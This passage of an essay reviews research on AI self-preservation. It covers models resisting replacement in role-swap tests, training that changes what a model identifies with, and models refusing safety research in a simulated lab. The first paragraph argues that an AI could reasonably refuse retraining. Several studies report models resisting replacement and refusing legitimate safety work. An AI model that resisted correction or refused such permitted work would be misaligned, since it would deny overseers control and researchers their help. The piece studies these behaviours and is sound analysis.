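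An AI could reasonably refuse any retraining, whether it would make the AI more or less capable, because retraining might change its goal. Bostrom and Ord's second test is more revealing. They imagine that a chemical in the water damages everyone's intelligence, and that people take a permanent treatment that exactly makes up for it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they originally were. Anyone who opposed enhancement should consider whether they would deliberately prevent this increase. Similarly, if an AI's operators gave it faster chips and it would not slow itself down again, then it objects to the risks of retraining and not to becoming more capable.

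### How current models respond to being replaced

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested for a related bias by swapping roles. The study gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its current AI with one that scored up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current AI and once as the candidate. A model's self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommended keeping the current AI when playing that role, but recommended the replacement when playing the candidate.

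The rate was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It was 78% for a version of Grok 4, 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. More reasoning usually lowered the rate. The table shows how it changed for two versions of Qwen3-30B when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt.

| Added to the prompt | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 33% |
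| A competitor will also answer | 81% | 39% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

The reasoning version's 33% is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. But both versions resisted less when the replacement was a modified version of the current model. Salib's argument gives no reason to trust such a successor, since retraining can change a model's goals.

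The results also don't fit his claim that more capable successors are more threatening. Resistance fell as the candidate's advantage grew, though the largest advantage was only five points. Some of the inconsistency may also come from models arguing for whichever side the prompt gave them. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b to judge as an outsider, it mostly agreed with the answer it gave as the candidate if the gap was large. If the gap was small, it mostly agreed with the answer it gave as the current AI, which suggests that the candidate's answer was often the biased one in those cases.

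A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. In a test with real model names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 89% of the time but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had stronger results, only 27% of the time.

A model may resist different changes depending on what it identifies with. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models on statements that identified "I" with one of five things: the model's weights, the running program, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. Although the statements expressed no wish to survive, models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before the training. Those trained to identify with their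 family became more willing to accept changes to everything except the family.

For models trained to identify with their goal, resistance to a new goal rose by only 8 points. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that a developer could make a model more or less willing to accept an upgrade without mentioning upgrades. When Hao and Ho gave the trained models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. An AI that does this can improve without treating the new version as a threat.

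Some models refuse to help change AI systems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused safety research, such as work to reduce self-preservation in models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, though a model that expected to be caught might have held back.

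When the research would change the assistant itself, some models objected that an AI should not help train itself without human oversight. But overall, models refused about as often when the research concerned a different model, so self-protection does not explain most of the refusals. The models also refused ordinary research, such as improving mathematical ability, much less often than safety research, which is nearly the reverse of what Manheim recommends.

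Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own prompts, test the results and decide when to stop. Both Claude models stopped in every run. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three rounds, and wrote that making further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". GPT-4o chose to stop in only one of nine runs, and when Stroganov extended another run beyond the usual limit of 20 rounds, it reached 101. The Claude models seem to have stopped because they found nothing left to fix, which is closer to System B's reason for refusing than to Salib's. Prompt changes are also easy to undo, so continuing posed little risk to them.

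Agents that keep improving themselves may not protect the values they started with. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes coding agents with different written values, such as openness or conservation. When the agents could rewrite those values in every round, the differences in their performance shrank to about a third of their earlier size. Agents that started with openness did worse than before, and those that started with conservation did better. Written values are easier to change than goals learned in training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an AI's goals would survive a long series of updates. If its goals drifted, an AI that would have refused a dangerous upgrade at the start might accept it later.
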